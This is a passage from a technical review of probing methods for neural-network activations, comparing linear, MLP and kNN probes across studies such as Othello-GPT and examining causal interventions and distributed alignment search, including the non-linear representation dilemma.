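*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* compares five kinds of probe on 113 yes-or-no datasets, with questions such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether one sentence implies another, and whether an athlete plays basketball. For each dataset, the researchers trained logistic regression, logistic regression on PCA components, kNN, boosted trees and an MLP on up to 1,024 last-token activations from Gemma-2-9B. At layer 20, where the probes did best overall, logistic regression had the highest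 test AUC more often than any other method.

This is a count of wins, so a lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 0.1. The amount of data also favoured simple probes, since each activation has 3,584 coordinates and there were at most 1,024 examples. For kNN, the researchers tuned only the number of neighbours, so a different distance, or removing a dominant direction first, might have improved its results.

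Agreement between probes also doesn't guarantee that they have found the intended concept. In one of the 113 datasets, the task is to tell whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text. The AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Because the probes read the last token, any of the five could have scored well from this difference alone.

In *Anticipating Errors Before Generation*, the probes had to identify which of 23 misconceptions, such as rounding down instead of up, lay behind a wrong answer to a maths question. Linear probes on six language models reached 41% to 47% accuracy, while always naming the most common misconception would get 9.6%. On macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare categories the same weight as common ones, the MLP scored between 0.024 below and 0.012 above the linear probe. These differences mean little, because the standard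 deviation of scores across test folds was as high as 0.09.

The MLP had a small but consistent lead, averaging 0.022, on the study's larger dataset, where the probes predict which concept a maths problem requires. The dataset's 15,384 examples come from only 3,846 problems, each appearing four times with the same label, so it has fewer independent examples than its size suggests. The study also used fixed settings for both probes, and more tuning could easily shift a gap of this size in either direction.

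Speech models give a similar result. Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Heard but Not Heeded*, used recordings of the same sentences in seven speaking styles, including happy, whispered and laughing, so the words alone do not reveal the style. They trained probes on three speakers and tested them on a fourth. The best linear probe on each of the four models identified the style correctly 82% to 85% of the time, against 14% for guessing. They also trained MLP probes at 19 layers across the models. The MLPs' accuracy ranged from 4.1 points below the linear probes' to 0.4 points above, and was 1.0 point below on average.

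Koduru and colleagues conclude that their linear probes are close to the limit of what any probe could decode. The negative differences cast doubt on this, because they suggest that the MLP was not trained well enough. Both probes also read activations averaged over the whole recording, so neither could detect anything that depends on when a sound occurs.

Li and Subramani compared linear and MLP probes on 25 models and six languages. Both probes identified a word's grammatical form, such as plural or past tense, with over 90% accuracy at most depths in every language except Turkish, where accuracy was slightly lower. For the word's dictionary form, the MLP was a little more accurate than the linear probe but less selective. The paper describes the dictionary form as increasingly nonlinear in deeper layers, a description that fits the accuracies but not the selectivities.

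Selectivity is a poor guide on this task because predicting a dictionary form, like the control task, mostly requires remembering one label per word. Selectivity was close to zero for both probes, but the two tasks are so similar that this could happen whatever the network stored.

Geometry also gives a reason to expect linear probes to do well on large models. In the earlier example with four clusters, the linear probe fails only because the clusters form a flat parallelogram. If the activations had a third coordinate, equal to 0.1 for the two true clusters and −0.1 for the two false ones, a linear probe could ignore the first two coordinates and classify every point correctly, as long as the clusters were tight enough. In general, if a dataset consists of $n$ tight clusters and the activations have at least $n - 1$ coordinates, a linear rule can produce any labelling of the clusters unless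 their centres all lie in a flat space of fewer than $n - 1$ dimensions. The activations of large models have thousands of coordinates, which is enough for thousands of clusters.

### Predicting whether a model will succeed

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest gaps in favour of an MLP. The researchers probed language models just before each model began to answer a question, to predict whether the answer would be right. One of the models was GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with three settings for how long it reasons. Success meant that the most common of five answers was correct for maths, and that at least one of five attempts worked for code. For a set of maths competition problems, the researchers also predicted the share of correct answers to each problem, and scored these predictions by rank correlation.

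| Target and probe | Low reasoning | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths success, linear (AUC) | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Maths success, MLP (AUC) | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Code success, linear (AUC) | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Code success, MLP (AUC) | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Share correct, linear (correlation) | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Share correct, MLP (correlation) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 |

Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that with longer reasoning, the information about success is still present but harder to separate linearly. The evidence is a 0.12 lead over the linear probe on maths at high reasoning. On the other two targets at the same setting, the linear probe was ahead, by 0.05 on code and 0.29 on the share of correct answers.

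The MLP's lead could also be noise. At high reasoning the model answered 92% of the maths questions correctly, which leaves few failures to train or test the probes on. The AUC is an average over three datasets, and one of them, AIME 2025, has only 30 questions. If the model failed on three of those, the AUC on that dataset would have a standard error of about 0.18. The MLP's training was also erratic. On another model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, it scored 0.56 while the linear probe scored 0.91, so its lead here is hard to trust.

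### When the linear probe was never trained

Some studies apply the model's own output layer to activations from earlier layers instead of training a linear probe. This method, called the logit lens, can miss linearly encoded information along directions that the output layer does not use.

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, used the lens to study function vectors. A function vector is a model's average activation on prompts that contain worked examples of a task, such as naming antonyms, minus its average activation on prompts without examples. Adding the vector to the residual stream can make the model perform the task without examples. Nadaf tried 12 tasks on six models and counted an answer as readable if it was among the ten highest-scoring tokens for more than 10% of the inputs at some layer.

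By this standard, the logit lens decoded the answer in 61 of the 72 combinations of task and model. A "tuned" lens, which here only rescales and shifts each coordinate before applying the output layer, added one more, and an MLP probe added five. None of these methods decoded the answer in the last five, even though steering with the function vector worked. The MLP's clearest success was naming a word's first letter on a Gemma model. The lens had the right letter in its top ten for 8% of the inputs, while the MLP did for 91%, compared with 35% on a control task with shuffled labels.

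Nadaf interprets the MLP's successes as evidence that the information is encoded nonlinearly. But Nadaf did not try an ordinary trained linear probe, which might have found the letter too.

The five unreadable cases are also less striking than they sound. Three of them involve naming an object's colour. Ten guesses cover nearly all the common colours, and the control probes scored 88% to 99% across the six models. The real probe had to beat its control by five points to count as a success, which was almost or completely impossible. Without the control, though, the study would have wrongly counted the MLP as reading colours on all six models.

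*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* has the same problem of interpretation. On Gemma-2-2B, the lens recovered none of the answers in the first 16 layers, while an MLP at the last of these layers got over 70% right in all five groups of tasks. But a trained logistic regression probe was over 93% accurate at every layer. That figure may overstate the probe's performance. If its task was to separate prompts whose answer was the steering target from the rest, the two classes were very unequal, and always choosing the larger one would score 88% for arithmetic. Still, the paper includes no comparison that rules out a linear encoding.

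The lens was a better predictor of where steering would work than the gap between the lens and the MLP. Across 24 pairs of concepts, such as two continents, the lens's best accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the effect of steering, depending on the model. Steering tends to work when the output layer turns the added direction into a higher score for the intended answer, but a trained probe can also succeed on directions that don't raise that score.

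### How Othello-GPT came to look nonlinear

The best-known disagreement between linear and nonlinear probes concerns a network trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and a move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line between two of the player's own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from 20 million random legal games. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board, but its top prediction for the next move was legal 99.99% of the time.

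It could not have done this by memorising games. When Li and colleagues removed every game with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the network still made legal predictions in 99.98% of cases. They therefore looked for the state of the board in its activations, with probes that labelled each square as black, white or empty. The error rates were as follows:

| Probe and network | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 |
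|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, untrained | 26.7% | 28.0% | 28.7% |
| MLP, untrained | 25.5% | 25.8% | 26.2% |
| Linear, trained | 21.9% | 20.6% | 22.2% |
| MLP, trained | 11.3% | 3.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probe did only slightly better on the trained network than on the untrained one, while the MLP probe made almost no errors on the later layers. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represents the board, it does not do so in a simple linear form.

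Two results gave good reason to think the network represents the board. At layer 7, the MLP probe outperformed the linear probe by 20.5 points on the trained network but only 2.5 on the untrained one, so the MLP could not simply have worked out the board from the list of moves. Editing the activations to change the state of a square also changed the network's predicted moves to match. The claim that the network represents the board has held up well, but the conclusion that the representation is nonlinear has not.

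In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used a linear probe on the same trained network to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. Its accuracy reached 99.6%, higher than both the best linear probe (75.0%) and the best MLP probe (98.7%) on the old labels.

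To see why, take one occupied square and write $c = +1$ if the disc is black and $-1$ if it is white. Write $t = +1$ if Black is about to move and $-1$ if White is. The disc belongs to the player about to move exactly when $c$ and $t$ match, so $m = ct$ is $+1$ for "mine" and $-1$ for "yours". Since $t^2 = 1$, it follows that

$$c = m\,t$$

The network stores $m$ linearly. The colour is the product of $m$ and $t$, the exclusive-or pattern from the earlier example, so an MLP can recover it but a linear probe cannot, which made the representation look nonlinear.

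In Li and colleagues' data, about 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would be right about 76% of the time. The linear probe's accuracy was 75%. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy after the network's first attention step. So the linear probe on the old labels had apparently learned which squares were occupied and almost nothing about colour. A breakdown of its errors by label would have revealed this.

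Training separate probes on each player's turns would have resolved the puzzle. When Black is about to move, $t$ is always $+1$, so the colour is $m$, and when White is about to move, the colour is $-m$. A linear probe trained on either half of the data should therefore distinguish black from white almost perfectly. The change of sign is a problem only for a probe trained on both halves together.

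Evidence from inside the network also supports "mine" and "yours" as the more natural description. Nanda and colleagues found some attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves and others that attend only to the opponent's. Each head switches between odd and even moves as the turn changes. A linear probe could also detect which discs the latest move had flipped.

One comparison in their paper exaggerates the benefit of relabelling. At the first position in the network that they list, the linear probe with the new labels scored 90.9% and the MLP with the old ones scored 63.4%. But guessing the most common state for each square and move number scores 61.8%, so the MLP was probably reading the network's input before any layer had processed it. The linear probe can't have been reading the same unprocessed input, because one move and its number in the game aren't enough to predict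 the board with 91% accuracy. From the next position on, the linear probe led by about one to six points.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. They recovered features of the board with up to 99% accuracy without supervision, and the features were very similar across models. This strengthens the case that such networks represent the board, but it doesn't settle which labels best describe a square.

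A kNN probe would probably not have helped with Othello-GPT. Two positions that agree on one square usually differ on many others, and all those differences add to the distance between the activations. This is the noise problem from the previous section, with real features of the board acting as the noise.

### Circles that a linear probe can read

A concept can also have a curved arrangement that a linear probe reads easily. Engels and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. They define a feature as irreducibly multi-dimensional if it cannot be split into lower-dimensional features that are independent of each other or never occur together. They also intervened on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and found that these models use the circles to answer questions such as which day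 comes two days after Monday.

Suppose that month $k$ lies at the angle $2\pi k/12$ on a circle of radius 1. To detect month $j$, a linear probe can use the direction that points at it, which gives month $k$ the score

$$\cos\frac{2\pi(k-j)}{12}$$

The score is 1 for the right month and at most 0.87 for any other, so a threshold of 0.93 picks out the right month. A linear probe with twelve such directions, one per month, can name every month correctly. The months lie on a circle, so a straight line can separate each one from the other eleven.

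Whether a linear probe can classify months arranged in a circle depends on how they are grouped. A straight line crosses a circle at most twice, so a linear probe can pick out any unbroken run of months, such as June to August, but not the odd-numbered months, which alternate with the even ones. When separating odd from even, a single line can classify at most 7 of the 12 months correctly, or 58%. If the examples of each month formed a tight cluster, a kNN probe would classify all 12 correctly, and an MLP could too.

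Real activations have many other coordinates, and in thousands of dimensions a linear probe can easily split twelve clusters into any two groups. It might then label odd-numbered months correctly by learning the twelve months one by one. To check whether the network represents oddness itself, a researcher would have to leave some months out of the training data and test the probe on those.

Numbering a circular concept can cause a similar problem. A linear probe trained to predict the month as a number from 1 to 12 will predict poorly around the new year, because December and January are neighbours on the circle but eleven apart as numbers. Predicting the sine and cosine of the month's angle on the circle avoids this, and a linear probe can read both directly.

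Concepts represented as circles, such as the months, show that not every concept is a single direction, but linear probes can still read them. Comparing a linear probe with an MLP won't reveal the circle, since both can classify the months perfectly. A researcher has to look at how the activations are arranged, for example by plotting the average activation for each month.

### Magnitudes that a linear probe cannot read

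Linear probes fail when a network stores information in the size of a vector rather than its direction. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* cites a study of small networks by Csordás and colleagues (2024) as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis. They trained recurrent networks to repeat a sequence of tokens. These networks read one token at a time and keep a single running vector. The smallest networks stored the token at each position at a different order of magnitude, while larger ones learned linear representations for the same task.

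A simplified version with one coordinate shows the difficulty. Let $a$ and $b$ each be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the network store

$$x = a + 0.1\,b$$

Suppose $x = a + 0.1b$ plus some noise, where $a$ and $b$ are each $+1$ or $-1$. Without the noise, $x$ is 1.1, 0.9, −0.9 or −1.1. The sign of $x$ gives $a$, so a linear probe can read $a$ perfectly. But $b$ is $+1$ at 1.1 and −0.9, and $-1$ at 0.9 and −1.1, so a linear probe, which has only one threshold, can get $b$ right for at most three of the four values. A nonlinear probe can read $b$ by working out $a$ and subtracting it. A nearest-neighbour probe can read $b$ without the subtraction if the noise is small compared with the gap of 0.2 between values of the same sign.

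A teaching puzzle from 2026 hides a feature in a similar way in a small text classifier, which detects eight properties of a short text, such as whether it mentions food, a colour or a country. In one hidden layer of 64 units, linear probes detected seven of the eight properties with an AUC of at least 0.995. For the eighth, whether the text mentions a country, the linear probe's AUC was 0.487, no better than chance, while an MLP probe reached 0.987.

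The classifier stores food and countries on the same axis. The sign of an activation's position on this axis indicates whether the text mentions food, and the position is closer to zero when the text mentions a country. The squared position detects countries with an AUC of 0.976. Food and countries are independent in the data, so the classifier isn't exploiting a correlation between them.

Unlike in Othello-GPT, combining the label with another does not explain the gap here. Exclusive-or, "and" and "or" combinations of any two of the other seven properties matched the country label in at most 51.2% of cases. Training separate probes on texts with and without food should still work, because the texts in each group lie on one side of zero. So this kind of split can show which variable a nonlinear probe relies on, but it doesn't prove that a simple relabelling exists. Proving that requires training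 a linear probe on the new label, as Nanda and colleagues did.

Training can also produce such arrangements. In a variant of the puzzle, the classifier was trained to stay accurate while preventing a linear probe from detecting countries. The linear probe's AUC fell to 0.52, while an MLP still reached 0.97. The texts about countries had split into two groups, with the other texts between them.

### When to run a nonlinear or kNN probe

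If a linear probe already scores close to the maximum, as it does for grammatical form in Li and Subramani's models, an MLP probe can improve on it only slightly. An MLP probe is most useful when the linear probe does badly and the researcher wants to claim that the concept is absent, especially if the network's behaviour suggests that it has the information, as Othello-GPT's legal moves did.

A nonlinear probe is also more likely to be informative when the network has little room to represent its features, or when training penalised features that a linear probe could read. Both conditions occur in the clearest examples of magnitude coding above. They are less typical of large language models, where comparisons so far have mostly found small gaps between linear and nonlinear probes. The larger gaps come either from unstable results or from comparisons without a trained linear probe.

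Computing time is rarely a good reason to skip the MLP. Nadaf trained 1,272 MLP probes, each with a control, in about 50 minutes on one GPU. Explaining why an MLP clearly outperforms a linear probe takes more work. The next step is to check whether the linear probe's errors fall on particular labels, and then to train separate linear probes on subsets of the data, such as each player's turns. Squared coordinates or the length of the activation can be used to test for magnitude coding.

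The case for kNN probes is weaker. They are probably most useful on small networks, or on a few directions that a researcher has already identified, where tight clusters can stand out from the noise. They can also help diagnose a failed MLP probe. If a kNN probe beats both a linear probe and an MLP on properly split data, the information is there and the MLP probably failed because of how it was trained. If a kNN probe does badly on the full activations of a large model, noise alone can explain the result.

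## Changing the network through a nonlinear map

To test whether a network uses a concept that a probe can read, a researcher has to change the concept in an activation and watch the output. This is simple with a linear probe, because its weights give one direction, and moving any activation along it raises the score. A nonlinear probe has no single direction that works for every activation. In the example with four clusters, where the concept is true when $x_1$ and $x_2$ have different signs, a false activation at (+1, +1) becomes true if $x_2$ falls below zero, but one at (−1, −1) becomes true if $x_2$ rises above zero.

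Researchers edit an activation through a nonlinear map either by following the probe's gradient from the activation's current value, or by training an invertible function that maps the activation to coordinates where a simple swap is enough.

### Moving an activation until the probe changes its answer

Training a probe means adjusting its weights to lower its loss. The same calculation can adjust the activation instead:

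1. Train an MLP probe $p$ on labelled activations and freeze it.
2. Take an activation $h$ from a normal run and choose the label $y'$ that the probe should read from it.
3. Compute how the probe's loss on $y'$ changes with each coordinate of $h$, and take a small step that lowers the loss:

$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha\, \nabla_h\, \mathrm{Loss}(p(h), y')$$

4. Repeat until the probe reads $y'$, put the edited activation back, and let the network finish its run.

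Li and colleagues used this method to change one square of the current board as represented in Othello-GPT. They edited the activation at the latest move and repeated the edit at later layers, because those layers could otherwise have restored the old board from the earlier moves. The network's predicted moves then matched the edited board, even for boards that no legal game can reach.

This is good evidence that the network uses the board state. The probe learned only from board labels, not from the network's predictions, so nothing in its training pushed the edits towards the right moves. Random damage to the activation would also be unlikely to produce the legal moves for one particular board.

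But an edit can reach the target probe score by producing an activation that the network would not normally produce. The small MLP from the four-cluster example computes $|x_1 - x_2|$, which is 2 when the signs differ and 0 when they match. Suppose we start from a false activation at (1.1, 0.9) and follow the slope until the score is 2. Each step raises $x_1$ and lowers $x_2$ by the same amount, so we end at (2, 0). This point gets the same score as real true examples, yet it is as far from the false cluster at (+1, +1) as from the true one at (+1, −1). The network may therefore still use the concept even if the output stays the same, and if the output changes, the unusual activation may be the reason.

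Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured how well such edits work. They gave BERT sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door" with the verb hidden. They then edited the activation at the hidden verb to switch the grammatical number of the subject ("boy") between singular and plural. The edit should leave the number of the nearby noun ("keys") unchanged. They read both properties from the edited activation with separate validation probes trained on different sentences.

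Their completeness score measures how close the validation probe's prediction comes to the intended one. Their selectivity score measures how little the prediction for the other noun changes. (This has nothing to do with Hewitt and Liang's selectivity.) Reliability combines the two:

$$R = \frac{2CS}{C + S}$$

An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but low completeness, so it gets a low reliability score.

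Three of the methods follow the slope of an MLP probe and limit how far each coordinate can move. FGSM takes one large step, PGD takes several smaller ones, and AutoAttack combines several procedures. All three come from research on fooling classifiers. AlterRep uses linear probes and pushes the activation across their boundaries. INLP and RLACE also use linear probes, but try to remove the concept rather than change its value. In BERT's final layer, the best setting of each method scored as follows:

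| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (nonlinear edit) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PGD (nonlinear edit) | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| AutoAttack (nonlinear edit) | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| AlterRep (linear edit) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| INLP (linear removal) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE (linear removal) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

All three nonlinear edits are more reliable than AlterRep in layers 1 to 9, while AlterRep leads in layers 10 to 12. No method was reliable at every layer. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may store grammatical number nonlinearly in early layers and more linearly near the output, where the last step needs classes that a linear rule can separate. They do not call this proof, and the evidence comes from one model and one task. An edit designed to fool one MLP may also fool a second, which would inflate the completeness scores of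 the nonlinear edits. However, the methods ranked in the same order at each layer when the validation probes were linear.

BERT's answers give another reason for caution with the nonlinear edits. Before any edit, BERT chose the right verb form 98.6% of the time. If it relies on the subject's grammatical number, reversing that number should bring its accuracy close to zero. AlterRep brought it that low in the final layer at most settings. The nonlinear edits could lower accuracy as much, but only at strengths above their most reliable setting, where they also disturbed the other noun.

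### Removing a concept instead of changing it

INLP and AlterRep use the same trained classifiers, so the difference in reliability comes from what they do with them. Changing singular to plural matches something that occurs in real text, since the sentence could have had "boys" instead of "boy", but no English sentence has a subject without number. Canby and colleagues think the validation probes do badly on activations from which a method has removed the number because they weren't trained on anything similar. If so, some of the low completeness comes from the measurement rather than the removal. But the network wasn't trained on such activations either, so its output is just as hard to interpret.

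INLP and RLACE remove only what a linear probe can read, so an MLP may still recover the concept. In the four-cluster example there would be nothing for them to remove, because logistic regression is already at chance. Nonlinear removal methods also exist, but Canby and colleagues did not test them, and they cite earlier work in which information that should have been removed could still be recovered.

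A more basic problem is that removing a concept completely can also remove other information the network needs. A probe that can read the signs of $x_1$ and $x_2$ can work out whether the signs differ. To stop every possible probe from doing this, a method has to destroy at least one of the signs, which the network may need for something else. Similarly, if real activations identify the whole input, a method that fully removes a concept must also remove enough other information to stop a probe from working the concept out. A drop in the network's performance is then poor evidence that it used the concept itself.

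### Swapping coordinates under a trained map

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, tests whether a network follows a particular algorithm. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as activation patching in transformed coordinates. A standard example is the hierarchical equality task. The input is four objects, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does:

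$$y = \big((a = b) = (c = d)\big)$$

One possible algorithm first works out whether $a$ and $b$ match, does the same for $c$ and $d$, and then compares the results. To test whether a network stores "$a$ and $b$ match" at some layer, a researcher does the following:

1. Choose how many coordinates should stand for this variable, and start with an untrained alignment map $\phi$, an invertible function from activations to new coordinates.
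2. Pick a base input and a source input. Suppose both pairs match in the base, but $a$ and $b$ differ in the source.
3. Run the algorithm on the base, but give the variable its value from the source. The left pair now counts as different and the right pair as matching, so the algorithm outputs "false".
4. Run the network on both inputs, apply $\phi$ to both activations, copy the chosen coordinates from source to base, and convert the result back:

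$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(m \odot \phi(h_{\text{source}}) + (1 - m) \odot \phi(h_{\text{base}})\big)$$

Here $m$ is 1 for the chosen coordinates and 0 for the others.

5. Continue the network's run from $h'$. Adjust $\phi$, but not the network, to make the output "false" more likely.
6. Repeat over many pairs of inputs, then test the finished map on new pairs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these on which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

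If $\phi$ leaves the activation unchanged, this is ordinary patching of individual coordinates. Usually, $\phi$ is a rotation. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes this version, which rotates both activations, swaps a subspace and rotates back. A rotation lets a variable lie along any set of perpendicular directions, but it cannot isolate a variable that the network stores nonlinearly.

For that, researchers can use a reversible network, or RevNet. Each of its layers splits the coordinates into two halves, $u$ and $v$, and computes

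$$u' = u + F(v) \qquad\quad v' = v + G(u')$$

where $F$ and $G$ can be any small neural networks. To invert the layer, one calculates $v = v' - G(u')$ and then $u = u' - F(v)$. $F$ and $G$ need not be invertible themselves, so stacking such layers gives a very flexible map that still has an exact inverse.

A flexible map has the same weakness as a flexible probe, because it can do the computing itself. Suppose a layer stores only $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a later layer works out whether their signs differ. Take the map

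$$\phi(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 x_2,\; x_2)$$

which is invertible as long as $x_2$ isn't zero. With a base at (+1, +1) and a source at (+1, −1), the new coordinates are (+1, +1) and (−1, −1). Copying the first coordinate into the base gives (−1, +1), which converts back to $x_1 = -1$ and $x_2 = +1$. The signs now differ, and the later layer outputs "true", as it should. The same thing happens for every pair of clusters, so IIA is 100% for the claim that this layer already stores whether the signs differ. In fact the layer stores two separate signs, and the multiplication happens in the map.

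DAS also lacks a safeguard that the Othello edits had. Those edits used a probe trained only on labels, so the network's output was an independent test. DAS instead trains its map to make the network produce the right output.

### Why a flexible enough map fits any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a limit on the map, DAS can match any network to any algorithm for the task the network solves. The theorem needs five assumptions:

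- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for text and for digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that would make the network give it.
- The network is deep and wide enough to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
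- The network solves the task.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time:

1. Since the inputs are countable, so are the activations they produce. There are uncountably many real numbers, so the map can give every activation a new set of coordinates in which each single coordinate is unique to that activation.
2. Different inputs have different activations, so each coordinate now identifies the entire input. Whatever variable the researcher assigns to a coordinate, its value follows from that coordinate.
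3. After a swap, one coordinate identifies the source and the others identify the base. No normal run produces this mixture, so the map is free to convert it back to any activation that nothing else is using.
4. The mixture identifies both inputs, which is enough to work out what the algorithm would answer after the same swap. The map converts the mixture to an activation that makes the network give that answer. There are uncountably many of these, so no two mixtures have to share one.

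Without a swap, the map has no such freedom, so the network has to solve the task on its own. The spare coordinate keeps the values of earlier variables available to later layers.

So the map in the proof is a huge lookup table that contains the algorithm's answers. The argument resembles Pimentel and colleagues' case that researchers learn nothing about the network from a perfect probe. Both arguments rely on activations that identify the input. Sutter and colleagues call the result the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers may miss a variable that the network stores nonlinearly if they allow only linear maps, but they will find whatever variable they look for if they allow every map.

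### What the maps find in practice

Sutter and colleagues tested whether a map of ordinary size can be trained to do this, which the existence proof leaves open. They used the hierarchical equality task and a three-layer MLP that solved it almost perfectly. With linear maps, IIA for the equality variables was much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones. Earlier researchers had seen the same pattern, and it looks like evidence about where the network keeps these variables. With a ten-layer RevNet as the map, the pattern disappeared because IIA was close to perfect at every layer.

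They also tried MLPs with random weights, which had learned nothing about the task. In the best of five runs, the most complex maps still reached over 80% IIA at the first layer, where guessing would give about 50%. As the MLP trained, simpler maps gradually reached similar IIA.

Language models gave an even clearer result. The task was indirect object identification, as in the earlier sentence about Mary and John. The models were four sizes of Pythia, a family of open models with published training checkpoints. The algorithm uses one variable, whether the names come in the order A, B, A or A, B, B, to choose between the two names. Only the two larger models learned the task in training. With RevNet maps at the middle layer, IIA was perfect on untrained models of all four sizes. It was lower on the two small models after full training, perhaps because their activations had bunched together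 in a few directions, making them harder for a map to tell apart.

In the largest of these models, with 410 million parameters, the result during training depended greatly on the map. The model started to learn the task at about step 3,000, but an eight-layer RevNet reached nearly perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including the first. One- and two-layer RevNets reached that level only later in training. A linear map came close to perfect IIA only in the fully trained model, and its IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

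The theorem doesn't cover these experiments, because an untrained network doesn't solve the task and so violates the fifth assumption. The experiments are also more worrying in practice than the theorem, because the maps were of ordinary size and were scored on test pairs.

The most direct evidence comes from networks whose algorithm was known in advance. The task used the two sides of a logical identity:

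$$(p \wedge q) \vee (q \wedge r) = q \wedge (p \vee r)$$

Both sides always give the same answer, but a network that computes the left side needs the values of $p \wedge q$ and $q \wedge r$, while one that computes the right side needs $q$ and $p \vee r$. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to store the left side's values in its second layer, and another to do the same with the right side's values. With a linear map, IIA was essentially perfect for the correct algorithm in both networks, but only about 75% for the wrong algorithm in the first network and 65% in the second. With a RevNet, both algorithms scored almost perfectly in both networks, so IIA no longer distinguished them. The training had made the linear map's task easier by placing the values in fixed coordinates.

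RevNets don't fit every algorithm, though. Another algorithm for the equality task copies the first object and does all the comparing later, and its IIA stayed near 50% with every map. The information was present, because no two of 1.28 million inputs had the same activation. But inputs with the same equality values had extremely close activations, which the RevNet apparently couldn't separate. It reached over 99% on its training pairs when there were only 1,000 of them, but no more than 55% when there were 1.28 million, so it couldn't learn the lookup table in the proof at that size.

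### Does the map work on new inputs?

The theorem proves only that a map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will work on unseen inputs. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge this limit and tested it on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. In their main experiment, the training and test sentences were different but could share names. When they used different names for testing, they could no longer find an alignment in the untrained model with the RevNet. In the trained model, IIA was still perfect with the RevNet and reasonably high with a linear map. In their discussion section, they report only that the map fails on new names and omit this difference between the trained and untrained models.

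This is the best argument that nonlinear maps can still be informative, because on this test the RevNet separates a model that has learned the task from one that hasn't. The map for the untrained model evidently depended on the particular names, whereas the trained model had something that worked for any name.

Testing on held-out inputs can detect a map that memorises, but a map that computes the answer itself will still pass. In the equality task the objects are random vectors, so practically every test input is new, yet the RevNet still reached over 80% on an untrained MLP. This is probably because comparing two short vectors is easy enough for the map to learn as a general rule. Control tasks for probes have the same limitation.

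Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but draw a different conclusion. They compare the theorem to a philosophical argument, made famous by Hilary Putnam and John Searle, that every physical object runs every program if "runs" is defined loosely enough. They keep a loose definition of "implements" but set a stricter standard for explanation. In their view, any map that passes gives a researcher real control over the network, so the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. To explain the network's behaviour, the algorithm must also help predict what the network will do on new inputs or after further training.

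They illustrate the difference with a circuit for the equality task that stores whether the left pair matches and what the final answer is, but not whether the right pair matches. An invertible map can compute the missing value from the other two, and swaps under that map have the effects that the usual algorithm predicts. The circuit therefore implements the algorithm by their definition. But if a child solved the task this way, one might not want to say that the child had noticed whether the right pair matched.

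Geiger and colleagues don't require linear maps, but linear maps are a reasonable first guess because later layers can easily read linear information. A variable that the network itself uses should generalize to new inputs. They cite work by Huang and colleagues (2025) in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict how a model would handle altered versions of a task. As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no case where a pretrained large language model stored a causal variable nonlinearly.

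The claim in their reply that Sutter and colleagues could not learn the required maps even with multi-layer reversible networks (RevNets) is too strong. It is true of the algorithm that copies the first object, but the RevNets nearly always succeeded for the other equality algorithms and for the language models.

Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, consider variables that each occupy a block of several coordinates. They prove that any invertible change within a block, linear or not, keeps the block's causal meaning. A change that mixes blocks may lose it. For example, suppose a map takes two yes-or-no coordinates and replaces the first with whether the two differ. Setting the original first coordinate to 0 then means copying the second new coordinate into the first, instead of setting the first to a fixed value. The risk in a nonlinear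 map therefore comes from how it combines information across variables, not from the nonlinearity itself.

### Spurious pathways under linear maps

Restricting researchers to linear maps rules out lookup tables, but linear maps can still link things that the network keeps apart. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a thought experiment. A language model correctly matches verbs to singular and plural subjects, and an added neuron records whether the subject is male or female. Nothing reads this neuron, so the model behaves exactly as before. DAS can still find a variable through which the subject's gender controls whether the verb is singular or plural.

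The arithmetic is short. Let $u$ be the extra neuron, −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman". Let $v$ be a direction that controls the verb, which is singular when $v$ is negative and plural when it is positive. Both subjects are singular, so say $v = -0.5$ for both. Now swap only the component along the diagonal between $u$ and $v$, from "woman" into "man":

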